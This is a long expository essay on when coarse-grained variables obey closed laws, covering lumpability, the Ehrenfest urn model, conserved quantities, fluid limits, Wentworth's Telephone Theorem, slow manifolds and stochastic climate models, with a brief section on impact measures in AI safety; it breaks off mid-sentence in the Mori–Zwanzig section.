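# Which coarse-grained variables are robust: conserved quantities, slow modes and closed descriptions

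## What does it mean for a coarse variable to have dynamics of its own?

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of matter in bulk from the motion of its parts. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10^19 molecules, and each collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody can predict where a given molecule will be even a moment from now, because each collision enlarges any tiny error in its direction. Physicists call this fast growth of small differences in the starting state sensitive dependence, or, popularly, the butterfly effect. Yet the pressure in a sealed bottle holds steady, and if someone compresses the air slowly, the pressure rises according to a law that doesn't include any molecule's position or speed.

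*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a gas as moving chaotically from one molecular arrangement to another, with nearly all the arrangements available to it looking the same from outside. This explains why the pressure stays constant, but not why some quantities, such as the density in a sound wave, change and still follow laws of their own. Most quantities that one could compute from the molecules follow no such law, so the few that do need a further explanation.

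### Microstates and macrovariables

A microstate is the complete description of a system at one moment. For a classical gas, it consists of the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrovariable is a function of the microstate that keeps only part of its information, such as the gas's total energy or its density in the left half of its container. The map from microstates to the values of a macrovariable is a coarse-graining, which treats all microstates with the same value as the same.

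Microstates can be grouped in many ways. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out that different measurements sometimes produce identical groups. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume groups the microstates exactly as measuring temperature and entropy does. Other measurements produce finer or coarser groups. Thermodynamics uses averages over the whole system, hydrodynamics uses the density of energy and matter at each place, and Boltzmann's description, which is finer still, uses the number of molecules near each position and velocity. Thermodynamics and hydrodynamics are both well tested, so the evidence does not single out one level of description. Shalizi and Moore argue that the observer chooses what to measure, but the dynamics determine whether that choice gives a good set of variables.

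### The commuting rule

A macrovariable has closure when its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives equilibrium thermodynamics and fluid dynamics as examples.

The simplest way for a variable to be closed is to obey a commuting rule. Write x for a microstate, T for one step of the microscopic dynamics and f for the coarse-graining. The rule holds if there is some law F, acting on the macrovariable alone, such that

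f(T(x)) = F(f(x)) for every microstate x.

The left side evolves the system and then coarse-grains the result, while the right side coarse-grains first and then evolves the coarse value. Closure of this kind requires both to give the same result. Two microstates in the same group must therefore always move to the same group, because otherwise F would need two different outputs for one input.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, applied this rule to cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to the values of their neighbours. In the automaton known as rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes, gave each group the value 1 only if all three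 cells were 1, and looked at the row every third step. The coarse row follows a much simpler law, rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This can be checked by hand. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier, which fill the group and both its neighbours. A change to the fine pattern that alters no group's value at the start can spread along the row without limit and never affect the coarse row.

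The example also shows that an exact coarse law can have little to describe. Under rule 128, every block of 1s between two 0s shrinks until it vanishes. In the extreme case, all microstates go into a single group and the commuting rule holds trivially. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) make this objection to treating consistency between levels as a sufficient test. They also allow for approximate closure, which most laws of bulk matter need.

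Zooming out far enough does not guarantee closure either. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (Jost, 2015) gives the example of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell fires. They are closed and quantitatively accurate at the level of the whole cell. One level down, the same quantities become probabilities that individual ion channels open or close, and one level up, networks of neurons need a different type of model. Jost considers levels with such closed and accurate descriptions rare, and asks why.

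A variable can break the commuting rule and still be closed in the wider sense. For example, the present position of a swinging pendulum does not determine the next one, because the pendulum may be moving left or right, but two successive positions give the velocity and so determine the next position. The position therefore has memory, meaning that its next value depends on its earlier values as well as its present one, whereas variables that obey the commuting rule have no memory.

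For random dynamics the rule needs a probabilistic form. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state alone. If one groups its states, the sequence of groups may or may not be a Markov chain too; lumpability is the property that it is. The condition is that, for any two groups A and B, every microstate in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

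Σ p(x → y), summed over all y in B, is the same for every x in A.

Chakraborty presents Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution, a property called strong lumpability, exactly when this condition holds. Weak lumpability requires this only for some starting distributions, so the grouped process may not be a Markov chain if the system starts from a different one. A grouping chosen at random will normally fail the strong condition.

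### Four molecules in two chambers

The standard illustration is a model that Paul and Tatyana Ehrenfest published in 1907. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, call it the oldest toy model for the Boltzmann equation, which describes how a dilute gas approaches equilibrium. The model has n molecules in a container with two connected chambers. At each step, a molecule chosen uniformly at random switches chamber.

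With n = 4, each molecule is either on the left or on the right, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) treats such microstates as the corners of a hypercube, with each step a move along one edge. The coarse variable is the number of molecules on the left. If it is 3, the next step moves one of those three molecules with probability 3/4, and the count falls to 2. With probability 1/4 it moves the molecule on the right, and the count rises to 4. These probabilities are the same whichever three molecules are on the left. The same holds for every other value of the count, so the count is strongly lumpable and therefore closed.

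| Count on the left | Microstates | Chance that the count falls | Chance that it rises | More than half on the left? | Chance of "yes" one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | yes | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |

The last two columns concern a coarser variable, whether more than half of the molecules are on the left. This variable is not closed, because "yes" covers counts of both 3 and 4. From 3, the majority ends in the next step with probability 3/4, while from 4 it cannot end in one step.

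A record of past answers helps a little. After "no, yes" the count must be 3, and after "no, yes, yes" it must be 4, so the variable has memory. But the record never fully makes up for the lost detail. After "yes, no, no, no" the count has gone from 3 to 2 to 1 and then either back to 2, with probability 3/4, or down to 0. An observer with only the record puts the chance of a "yes" next at 3/8. An observer who can see the molecules knows the current count, and so knows whether the chance is 1/2 (if the count is 2) or 0 (if the count is 0).

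If m of the n molecules are on the left now, the expected number there after one step is (1 − 2/n)m + 1, so the expected distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2/n at each step. For four molecules that factor is one half, so the average count starting from 4 goes to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. The expected count depends only on the current count, not on which molecules are on the left. At equilibrium, specifying the microstate takes n bits, but specifying the count takes only about ½ log₂(πen/2) bits by Chakraborty's formula, or about 34 bits for 10^20 molecules.

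Chakraborty attributes the closure of the count to a symmetry. Relabelling the molecules in any way leaves the dynamics unchanged, and two microstates have equal counts exactly when some relabelling turns one into the other. The result is therefore fairly insensitive to the details of the model. In the version in *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the chosen molecule moves only with some probability q, and the count is still closed. Dekkers and Landsman find it odd that exactly one molecule should jump at each step, since the others would somehow have to stay put. They prefer a variant in which every molecule jumps independently with the same probability, which also has the symmetry.

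In a real gas, the chance that a molecule crosses next depends on where the molecules are as well as on how many are on each side. If the molecules on the left happen to crowd around the opening, more of them will cross in the next instant than if they sit at the far wall. The Ehrenfest model gives every molecule the same chance of moving, wherever it is, so the count alone determines the probabilities.

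### Why AI safety researchers care

An impact measure is a penalty on an AI system for how much it changes the world compared with a baseline, usually the world in which the AI did nothing or was never switched on. The most naive version in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) penalises the distance between the world's present state and an initial one. If "state" means the microstate, sensitive dependence on small changes makes the comparison useless. A robot that lifts a cup stirs the air, and soon nearly every molecule in the room is somewhere different from where it would have been, so lifting the cup scores about as badly as wrecking the kitchen. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that a heavy penalty then stops the AI from acting at all, while a penalty light enough to permit action may let real damage through, because the measure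 cannot separate damage from chaotic change. The measure therefore has to track chosen features, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) defines impact over a coarse-graining of the world. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the air pressure in Dhaka as an example of a suitable feature and the positions of atoms as an unsuitable one. Physicists have long experience of picking a few good variables out of an enormous number, so we might hope that physics could supply a principle for the choice.

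### Four senses of "robust"

Whether a coarse variable can have dynamics of its own depends on what one wants from it. People call a coarse variable robust for at least four reasons, and it can be robust in one sense but not in another.

A coarse variable may persist, meaning that its value stays the same or changes slowly, as the energy of an isolated gas does. A variable can have either persistence or closure without the other. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of molecules on the left is closed but changes at every step. If a million molecules all start on the left, "more than half are on the left" stays true for at least 500,000 steps, but it is not closed, because how soon it can become false depends on the exact number on the left.

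A variable may instead be robust in the sense of closure: its own history is enough to predict it, however quickly it changes.

Whether a variable resists small disturbances is a separate question from whether it persists or is closed. In the Ehrenfest model, moving one extra molecule across changes the count, but the expected effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/n at every step and eventually disappears. In the cellular automaton called rule 150, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. Rosas and colleagues show that, on a ring of cells, this rule never changes whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. That parity is closed and persists forever if the system is left alone, but flipping a single cell reverses it permanently.

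The remaining sense is resistance to deliberate interference by an agent who knows the details and uses them. This resistance depends on what the agent can control. Rosas and colleagues observe that someone who wants to control future counts in the Ehrenfest model need only set the present count, and that arranging particular molecules adds nothing. But this assumes that the molecules are still picked at random afterwards. An agent who picks them can take one from the right-hand chamber at every step and empty it of a million molecules in at most a million steps, which random picking would almost never do.

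## Why do conserved quantities outlast other information?

The total energy of an isolated gas stays constant because collisions don't change it. It is less obvious why almost nothing else about the gas lasts, and why the few quantities that do last are also the ones that lead to closed laws.

### What collisions erase

At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, nearly 200 times its own diameter. If its direction is known with a tiny error, the predicted point of impact on the next molecule will be slightly off. Because the target is so small compared with the distance travelled, the error in the rebound angle will be nearly 200 times as large. Ten collisions take about one and a half nanoseconds and multiply the error by more than 10^22.

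Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so the exact microstate still contains everything about the past. But that information is now in decimal places of the molecules' positions and velocities that no instrument can read, and in correlations between molecules that have collided. Even slight uncertainty about the initial state, or noise from outside, makes this information useless for prediction.

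Collisions do not amplify an error in the total energy. When two identical hard-sphere molecules collide, the sum of their velocities stays the same, and so does the sum of the squares of their speeds. If one molecule leaves with more energy than expected, the other leaves with exactly that much less. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the full list of quantities that collisions conserve in this way. A function of one molecule's velocity, summed over the two colliding molecules, has the same total before and after every possible collision only if it is a combination of the constant 1, the three components of velocity and the square of the speed. These correspond to the number of molecules, the momentum and the energy.

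The same list determines the distribution of velocities that the gas settles into. The Boltzmann equation describes the density f of molecules at each position and velocity. Bodineau and colleagues explain that under this equation collisions keep producing entropy unless log f is, at each place, a combination of those same five functions. f is then a bell curve in velocity, completely specified by density, mean velocity and temperature. If a gas at rest starts with half its molecules moving at 300 metres per second and half at 600, then after several collisions per molecule its distribution of speeds will be practically the same as that of any other sample of the gas with the same density and energy. In a sealed bottle, the gas loses even its momentum, because the walls absorb it.

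### Why local densities change slowly

The total energy of the bottle never changes, so it has no dynamics to describe. The energy in one corner does change, but only when energy crosses the corner's boundary. In one dimension, if q is the amount of a conserved quantity per unit length and j is its flow, then

∂q/∂t = −∂j/∂x.

A quantity that the dynamics does not conserve can disappear locally. If one corner of a gas has an excess of unusually fast molecules, collisions remove it within a few collision times, however large the corner is. Energy is conserved, so an excess of it has to move out of the corner, which takes longer when the corner is larger because the energy has further to travel.

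Heat in still air flows from warm to cold in proportion to the temperature gradient, so j = −D ∂q/∂x, where D is the diffusion coefficient. Substituting this into the conservation law gives ∂q/∂t = D ∂²q/∂x². Taking the second derivative of a sine-wave pattern of wavelength L multiplies it by −(2π/L)², so the pattern keeps its shape while its amplitude decays at the rate D(2π/L)². For heat in air, D is about 2 × 10^-5 square metres per second.

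| Wavelength | Time for the pattern to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.0013 seconds |
| 1 cm | 0.13 seconds |
| 10 cm | 13 seconds |
| 1 m | 21 minutes |
| 10 m | 35 hours |

A tenfold increase in wavelength makes the pattern last a hundred times longer, because diffusion is a random walk, in which covering ten times the distance takes a hundred times as many steps. In a real room, warm air rises and carries heat much faster than diffusion does, so the longer times apply only if nothing stirs the air. Differences in pressure travel as sound instead of diffusing. A sound wave one metre long repeats about every three milliseconds, which is still about 20 million times the interval between a molecule's collisions.

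Electrons in metals generally do not conserve momentum. *Bad metallic transport in a cold atom Fermi-Hubbard system* (2018) explains that in most materials they lose it to vibrations and defects of the crystal. Even a spatially uniform current then decays at a fixed rate, so momentum is not a slow variable. In an ordinary fluid, the densities of mass, momentum and energy are the only slow variables, according to *Gravity and a Geometrization of Turbulence* (2010).

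### From conservation laws to fluid equations

Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, explain how these slow densities come to obey closed laws. Newton's laws give an exact continuity equation for mass, for energy and for each of the three components of momentum. These equations are not closed yet, because the flows in them depend on individual molecules.

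The missing step is local equilibrium. Collisions settle the velocities in a small region long before its densities have changed much, so the region is always close to the equilibrium state for its current density, mean velocity and temperature. Averaging the flows over that state turns them into functions of the densities themselves. The results are the Euler equations, for density ρ, velocity u, energy density E and pressure p:

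∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρu ⊗ u) + ∇p = 0

∂E/∂t + ∇·[(E + p)u] = 0

The middle line stands for three equations, one per direction, so there are five equations for six unknowns. The equation of state, which gives the pressure for each density and temperature, closes the system. Fluids as different as air and water therefore obey equations of the same form, with different equations of state. The next correction accounts for regions not quite in equilibrium with their neighbours. It adds viscosity and heat conduction, giving the Navier–Stokes equations.

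### What mathematicians have proved

This argument assumes local equilibrium. Pulvirenti and Simonella consider proving it an open problem for particles that obey Newton's laws alone, because nobody can show that such systems mix well enough. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert called for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the behavior of atoms, and the route that has succeeded goes through the Boltzmann equation.

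Boltzmann's derivation requires colliding molecules to be nearly independent of each other. Molecules that have collided before are no longer independent, so a proof has to show that repeat collisions hardly matter. Oscar Lanford proved this in 1975, but only for times so short that most of the particles had not yet collided even once, according to Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025).

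Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, removed this limit for a gas in a box, extending their 2024 proof for a gas in unbounded space. They represent each possible history of collisions as a diagram and cut complicated diagrams into small pieces whose probabilities they can bound. Histories with many repeat encounters contribute almost nothing. Combined with older results on the Boltzmann equation, their proof yields the compressible Euler equations and, for gases close to equilibrium, the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations.

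The theorem has several assumptions:

- The molecules are hard spheres in a two- or three-dimensional box without walls, where a sphere that leaves on one side re-enters on the other.
- They start out almost independent of each other.
- The Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution for the whole period, and so do the fluid equations, which excludes shock waves.
- The gas is dilute. As the diameter ε of the spheres shrinks, their number N grows so that Nε² (in three dimensions) stays fixed, and the share of the volume that they fill goes to zero.

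To reach the fluid equations, the collision rate α = Nε² must then go to infinity, either after ε has gone to zero or extremely slowly as ε does so. The theorem requires α times the duration to be much smaller than the square root of log|log ε|. For air in a box one metre across, that square root is about 1.75, while α is about 3 million. The theorem therefore shows that the fluid equations follow in an idealised limit, but it gives no error bound for a real roomful of air.

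Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, objects that a gas this dilute is not a real fluid, and that independence fails in a dense one. The first point is correct. Pulvirenti and Simonella put it more precisely when they say that this route can produce only the perfect-gas pressure law, p = ρT, whereas the pressure of a real fluid depends on the forces between its molecules. The second point does not affect the proof, because the limits the theorem allows keep the gas dilute throughout. For dense fluids, Bodineau and colleagues report a full derivation only for models with added randomness.

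The result has held up since. *Annals of Mathematics* has accepted the 2024 proof, and Kenig (2026) describes the work in *On particles and waves*, a tribute to Deng's 2026 Fields Medal. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) extends the Boltzmann step to molecules that repel each other at short range. It also describes an October 2026 OpenAI preprint that covers some forces with attractive parts. Neither paper extends the fluid equations to dense matter.

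### Long-time tails and integrable systems

Some information about quantities that a gas does not conserve lasts much longer than the few collisions suggested by the account so far. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright found an example in 1970, in computer simulations of hard disks and spheres. They measured how strongly a particle's velocity correlates with its later velocity. Theory predicted exponential decay, but the correlation fell only as t^(−d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. After 100 mean collision times, an exponential that falls by a factor of e in each one is about 4 × 10^-44, while the three-dimensional power law, with t measured in mean collision times, gives 100^(−3/2), or one thousandth.

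A particle's velocity stays correlated with its earlier values for a long time because momentum is conserved. *Effective theories for real-time correlations in hot plasmas* explains that a particle's surroundings can share a small net velocity, which biases the particle's own velocity after its collisions. The bias fades only as the momentum or the particle diffuses away. In d dimensions, the momentum spreads over a volume proportional to t^(d/2) by time t, so the share left near the particle falls as t^(−d/2). Isobe (2008), in *Long Time Tail of the Velocity Autocorrelation Function*, repeated the two-dimensional simulation with a million disks and found a decay slightly faster than 1/t but still much slower than exponential.

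Because of these long-time tails, a description in terms of the conserved densities alone is not quite closed. In fluid equations, only the starting values of the fluid variables affect what happens later. *Non-Hydrodynamic Initial Conditions are Not Soon Forgotten* (2021) shows that for diffusing electrons in a disordered material, the starting values of other variables also keep affecting the density, and their effect fades as a power of time. An accurate equation for the density alone would therefore need a memory term.

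Conservation gives a short description only if a system conserves few quantities, so integrable systems, which conserve many, are another exception to this account. When identical hard rods on a line collide, each pair swaps velocities, so the full list of velocities never changes. A million rods therefore have a million conserved velocities, and their distribution never settles into a bell curve unless it started as one. *Generalized hydrodynamics, quasiparticle diffusion, and anomalous local relaxation* (2019) explains that fluid-like equations still exist for such systems, but that they need one equation per conserved quantity.

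Small departures from integrability make the extra quantities decay. In *Crossover from generalized to conventional hydrodynamics in nearly integrable systems* (2026), this decay is exponential over some time τ, and ordinary fluid equations apply well after τ. If τ is long, the extra quantities are still slow variables, although they are not exactly conserved.

### The Telephone Theorem

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth generalizes the argument that only conserved information lasts in *The Telephone Theorem*. He named the theorem after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. He wants to explain why people describe the world with the concepts they do, and he later developed the idea into the theory of natural latents.

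Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … its successors, each depending only on the one before. For a gas, Mₙ could be the microstate after n seconds. For the heat of a toaster, it could be the state of the nth layer of air around it. The argument then has four steps:

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It can never rise along the chain, because M₀ affects each message only through the previous one.
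2. It cannot fall below zero either. If it is finite at the start, it must therefore level off at some limit, which may be zero.
3. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing.
4. If a step loses exactly nothing, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give the same probabilities for M₀. Those probabilities are a function of Mₙ and also a function of Mₙ₊₁, so there are functions with fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint, and its value carries all the information about M₀ that is left.

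For instance, if players pass on a single yes or no and each gets it wrong 1% of the time, about 0.92 bits of information remain after one step and about 0.013 after a hundred. If the players also preserve the length of the message perfectly, the last player still receives the correct length. In a box of gas, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are preserved in the same way.

This argument depends on noise. In a deterministic, reversible gas, each microstate fixes the next and the previous one, so the whole microstate satisfies the constraint and the mutual information never falls. Wentworth therefore appeals to quantum uncertainty as the source of noise, which chaos quickly amplifies.

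The constraint need not hold exactly at any finite step. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, with an independent random error in each, and throws the first away. Each new piece is then copied twice and thrown away in the same way, and so on. If the typical error is 1 millimetre, a single piece is typically off by 10 millimetres after 100 rounds, because the errors along its ancestry add up. The average length of all the pieces stays within about 1 millimetre of the original length however long the process continues, because the first round adds an error with variance 1/2 to the average, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/8, and the total never exceeds 1. The average also changes less and less from one round to the next. The surviving information is in this average rather than in any single string. Wentworth suspects that constraints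 which hold only in the limit always involve averages of this kind, but he has not proved it.

In a reply to the post, under the heading "Uncharitable Summary", a commenter argues that the mathematics is close to a tautology. They take the theorem to amount to the claims that the probabilities Mₙ gives for M₀ are all one needs from Mₙ to predict M₀, and that information cannot keep falling forever. They also point out that the proof of the fourth step assumes a step with exactly zero loss, while real information may keep leaking ever more slowly. They add that the theorem concerns what later messages reveal about one fixed message, which does not show that one can discard details of nearby things when predicting many different distant ones. The commenter also sees no general way to find the constraints.

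A reply in the discussion of *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* partly answers the last objection. It notes that the conserved quantities of a Markov process correspond to eigenvectors of its transition matrix with eigenvalue 1. These eigenvectors are functions whose expected value after one step equals their present value. Anyone with the matrix can compute them, but for a gas the matrix is far too large to write down.

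The restriction to the limit seems the more serious problem in practice. Under the theorem, a metre-wide pattern of heat counts as lost because it eventually fades, but for twenty minutes it is among the most useful facts about the air in the room. Another commenter in the same discussion proposes looking at "conditionally conserved" quantities, such as the colour of a material, which lasts as long as the material does not melt or otherwise change phase. The commenter suspects that these account for all the information available at a distance, but reports difficulty proving it.

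### Conserved but fragile

The theorem doesn't require the surviving information to withstand errors or be easy to read. In the cellular automaton rule 150, for example, the parity of the number of 1s lasts forever, but flipping a single cell reverses it, and the rule then preserves the wrong value. The rule preserves parity because each old cell contributes to three new cells, and three is odd, so the new cells have an odd total exactly when the old cells did.

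The parity is also nearly impossible to measure. On a ring of 1,000 cells, an observer who misreads each cell with probability 1% gets the parity right with a probability less than one billionth above one half.

Rule 60 has the opposite defect. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of itself and its left neighbour is 1, so each old cell contributes to two new ones and the new total is always even. Flipping any cell at any time can change the parity, but the total is even again one step later, because its parity carries no information about the past.

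The Ehrenfest model has a similar parity. One molecule switches chambers at each step, so the number on the left alternates between odd and even. After a very long time, all we can infer about the starting number from the present one is whether it was odd or even. Under the theorem, parity therefore survives and the count does not, even though a single misplaced molecule reverses the parity and the count describes the gas far better for any practical purpose. The parity has eigenvalue −1, so the eigenvalue method detects it only when applied to every second step. If the chosen molecule sometimes stays where it is, information about the starting parity is gradually lost too.

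Energy is a better variable than parity because it is the sum of many small contributions, so disturbing one molecule barely changes the total. But energy does not recover from a disturbance either. If someone adds a joule to a perfectly insulated bottle of air, the bottle keeps it forever, whereas the Ehrenfest count recovers on average.

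## When do fast variables follow slow ones?

Many useful variables change slowly without being exactly conserved. The derivation of the fluid equations relied on slow variables, because collisions settle the distribution of velocities in a gas long before its local densities change. The same reasoning works for systems with no conserved quantities, as long as some of their variables change much faster than the others.

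### One slow and one fast variable

Consider two variables that obey

dx/dt = −y

ε dy/dt = x − y

where ε is a small positive number, say 0.01. If x stood still, y would approach it, and the difference between them would shrink by a factor of e every 0.01 units of time. But x takes about one unit of time to change much, so y is soon close to x. Putting y = x into the first equation gives a closed law for x alone, dx/dt = −x.

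This law is slightly wrong, because x keeps moving while y approaches it. To correct it, we can look for a line y = cx that the system never leaves once it is there. On such a line dy/dt = c dx/dt = −cy = −c²x. The second equation then becomes −εc²x = x − cx, so

c = 1 + εc².

For ε = 0.01 the solutions are c ≈ 1.010 and c ≈ 98.99. On each line both variables decay at the rate c, and every solution of the full system is the sum of a part that decays at the rate 1.010 and a part that decays at the rate 98.99. The faster part vanishes almost at once, leaving the system close to the line y = 1.010x. This line is the slow manifold, the surface in state space on which fast variables are functions of slow ones, and the closed law on it is dx/dt = −1.010x. If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, then after 0.1 units of time x has fallen by about 9%, while the distance from the slow manifold has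 shrunk by a factor of about 20,000.

Even so, x does not obey the commuting rule exactly, because its initial motion depends on where y started. The slightly different variable x − 0.0101y does obey it exactly, since it decays at exactly the rate 1.010 from every starting point.

The two rates get closer as ε grows. At ε = 0.2 they are 1.38 and 3.62, so a slow manifold still exists, but the system takes a while to reach it. The rates are equal at ε = 1/4, and for larger ε the equation for c has no real solution. Both variables then oscillate as they decay, and neither follows the other.

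### Fenichel's theorem

Neil Fenichel proved in the 1970s that slow manifolds also exist in nonlinear systems of the form dx/dt = f(x, y) and ε dy/dt = g(x, y), where x and y can each stand for many variables. Setting ε to zero turns the second equation into the constraint g(x, y) = 0, which defines a surface. In the example above, the surface is the line y = x.

The theorem requires f and g to be smooth and the piece of surface to be bounded and closed. Its main condition is that every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to y has a real part that stays away from zero. Near the surface, with x held fixed, y approaches it exponentially if the real part is negative and moves away exponentially if it is positive. Fast variables follow slow ones only if all the real parts are negative, as in the example, where the only eigenvalue is −1.

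Under these conditions, the full system has a slow manifold within a distance of order ε from the surface for small enough ε (*Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems*, 2019). A trajectory on the slow manifold can leave only at its edge, and the motion along it approaches the simplified motion as ε goes to zero. By the same theorem, nearby states divide into fibres, one through each point of the slow manifold, and the dynamics carry all states on one fibre to the same later fibre. Grouping states by fibre therefore satisfies the commuting rule exactly. In the example, the fibres are the lines on which x − 0.0101y is constant.

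There are usually many slow manifolds that satisfy the theorem, all exponentially close together, and *Reduced models of cardiomyocytes excitability* (2020) notes that it rarely matters which one is used. The theorem also doesn't specify how small ε has to be.

The condition on eigenvalues can fail partway along a surface. The van der Pol equations, dx/dt = y and ε dy/dt = y − y³/3 − x, describe an electrical oscillator. As x rises to 2/3, y falls smoothly to 1, where the eigenvalue 1 − y² reaches zero. The surface folds back there, and y jumps to −2. For x between −2/3 and 2/3, y has two stable values, one while x is rising and one while it is falling. In this range, the present value of x is not enough to predict its next value, but its recent past is.

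### The slaving principle

In these examples the gap between timescales is built into the equations through ε. The physicist Hermann Haken studied systems that develop such a gap by themselves, because they are close to an instability. A simple case is

du/dt = λu − us

ds/dt = −s + u²

A small disturbance in u dies away if λ is negative and grows slowly if λ is slightly positive. With λ = 0.01, u needs about 100 units of time to change much, whereas s settles in about one. So s stays close to u², and u obeys the closed law du/dt = λu − u³ and grows until it levels off at 0.1.

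Haken called this the slaving principle and the slow variable u the order parameter. In a laser, the order parameter is the strength of the light wave that begins to grow once the power supplied passes a threshold, and the fast variables describe the atoms. Eliminating a fast variable is different from ignoring it, because u would grow forever if s were simply deleted from the equation.

The principle applies only near the threshold. At λ = 1, u and s change equally quickly, so s can't keep up with u.

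### Chaotic fast variables

Molecules and weather never settle to a fixed value, so no surface of the kind in Fenichel's theorem describes them, but the slow variable may still respond only to their average. If y in the first example fluctuates chaotically around x instead of approaching it, the fluctuations in dx/dt = −y largely cancel, and x again obeys dx/dt ≈ −x.

*Stochastic Climate Theory* (Gottwald, Crommelin and Franzke, 2016) gives the general rule for a slow variable x that obeys dx/dt = f(x, y), where y stands for the fast variables. One holds x fixed, lets y run long enough to cover the states it visits, and averages f(x, y) over those states. The closed law is then dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) is that average.

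The fluctuations don't fully cancel when ε is not zero. If they have size 1 and last about 0.01 units of time, x receives about 100 nearly independent pushes of size 0.01 in one unit. Their sum is typically about 0.1, since random pushes add up as the square root of their number. Over long periods, or if the fluctuations are strong, this sum can matter more than the average. By the central limit theorem, its distribution is close to a bell curve whatever the details of the pushes, so a closed law for x only needs added random noise of the right strength.

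Gottwald and colleagues list several gaps in the mathematics. For deterministic chaotic systems, the proofs they review require that the slow variables do not affect the fast ones, which is rarely true in practice. If the behaviour of the fast variables changes abruptly at some value of x, F may jump there, and the averaged equation may not have a unique solution. If the fast variables alternate between chaos and long quiet spells, the ordinary central limit theorem fails, and the noise contains jumps of all sizes. Gottwald and colleagues mention that researchers have found such noise in ice cores from the last ice age.

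### Hasselmann's climate model

The oceanographer Klaus Hasselmann applied these ideas to climate in *Stochastic climate models* (1976). He divided the climate system into weather, which changes over a few days, and slow variables such as sea surface temperature, ice cover and vegetation, which change over months or longer. Earlier models had kept only the average effect of weather on the slow variables. Most of the simple models settled to a constant climate, so their users had to attribute any variation to outside causes such as changes in the sun.

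Hasselmann kept the fluctuations as random noise. He compared the slow variables to a large particle in a fluid, which wanders because much smaller particles keep hitting it. Days of weather add up to a random walk in ocean temperature, so the typical temperature change grows as the square root of time. This explains, without invoking an outside cause, why climate records vary more at lower frequencies.

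A pure random walk would wander without limit. By Hasselmann's estimate, weather alone would change the ice cover by as much as an ice age does within about a century. Since this does not happen, something must pull the climate back, and the simplest model that includes such a pull is

dx = −κx dt + σ dW

where κ is the strength of the pull and σ dW is noise. The variable x is now a Markov process, but its own history cannot predict it well for long. Hasselmann estimated that the skill of climate forecasts would reach at most about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, once credit for merely predicting no change or the long-term average is excluded.

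For a particle in a fluid, the drag and the random kicks both come from collisions with molecules, so measuring one gives the other. *A fusion of concepts* (2026) points out that Hasselmann's model has no such link between the pull and the noise. Weather is not in thermal equilibrium, so its statistics must come from observations or detailed simulations.

### Memory and the Mori–Zwanzig equation

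Slow manifolds and averaging both give approximate laws for x. In the first example we can instead eliminate y exactly. Solving the second equation for y gives

y(t) = e^(−t/ε) y(0) + (1/ε) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s/ε) x(t − s) ds

and substituting this into the first gives

dx/dt = −(1/ε) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s/ε) x(t − s) ds − e^(−t/ε) y(0).

The integral is a weighted average of past values of x, and the weight e^(−s/ε)/ε is called the memory kernel. With ε = 0.01, 99% of the weight falls on the last 0.046 units of time, during which x changes by less than 5%. Replacing x(t − s) with the present value x(t) therefore gives dx/dt ≈ −x again. If we instead put x(t − s) = e^(cs) x(t), because x was slightly larger in the past, we get c = 1/(1 − εc), or c = 1 + εc². The memory therefore accounts for the whole 1% correction.

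The last term depends on the starting value of y. An observer who sees only x doesn't know that value, so has to treat the term as noise. Here it disappears within a few hundredths of a unit of time and shifts x by only about 0.01 y(0) in total.

Gottwald and colleagues use a linear example like this one, taken from a textbook by Robert Zwanzig, to introduce the Mori–Zwanzig equation. For any smooth dynamics and any choice of variables x,

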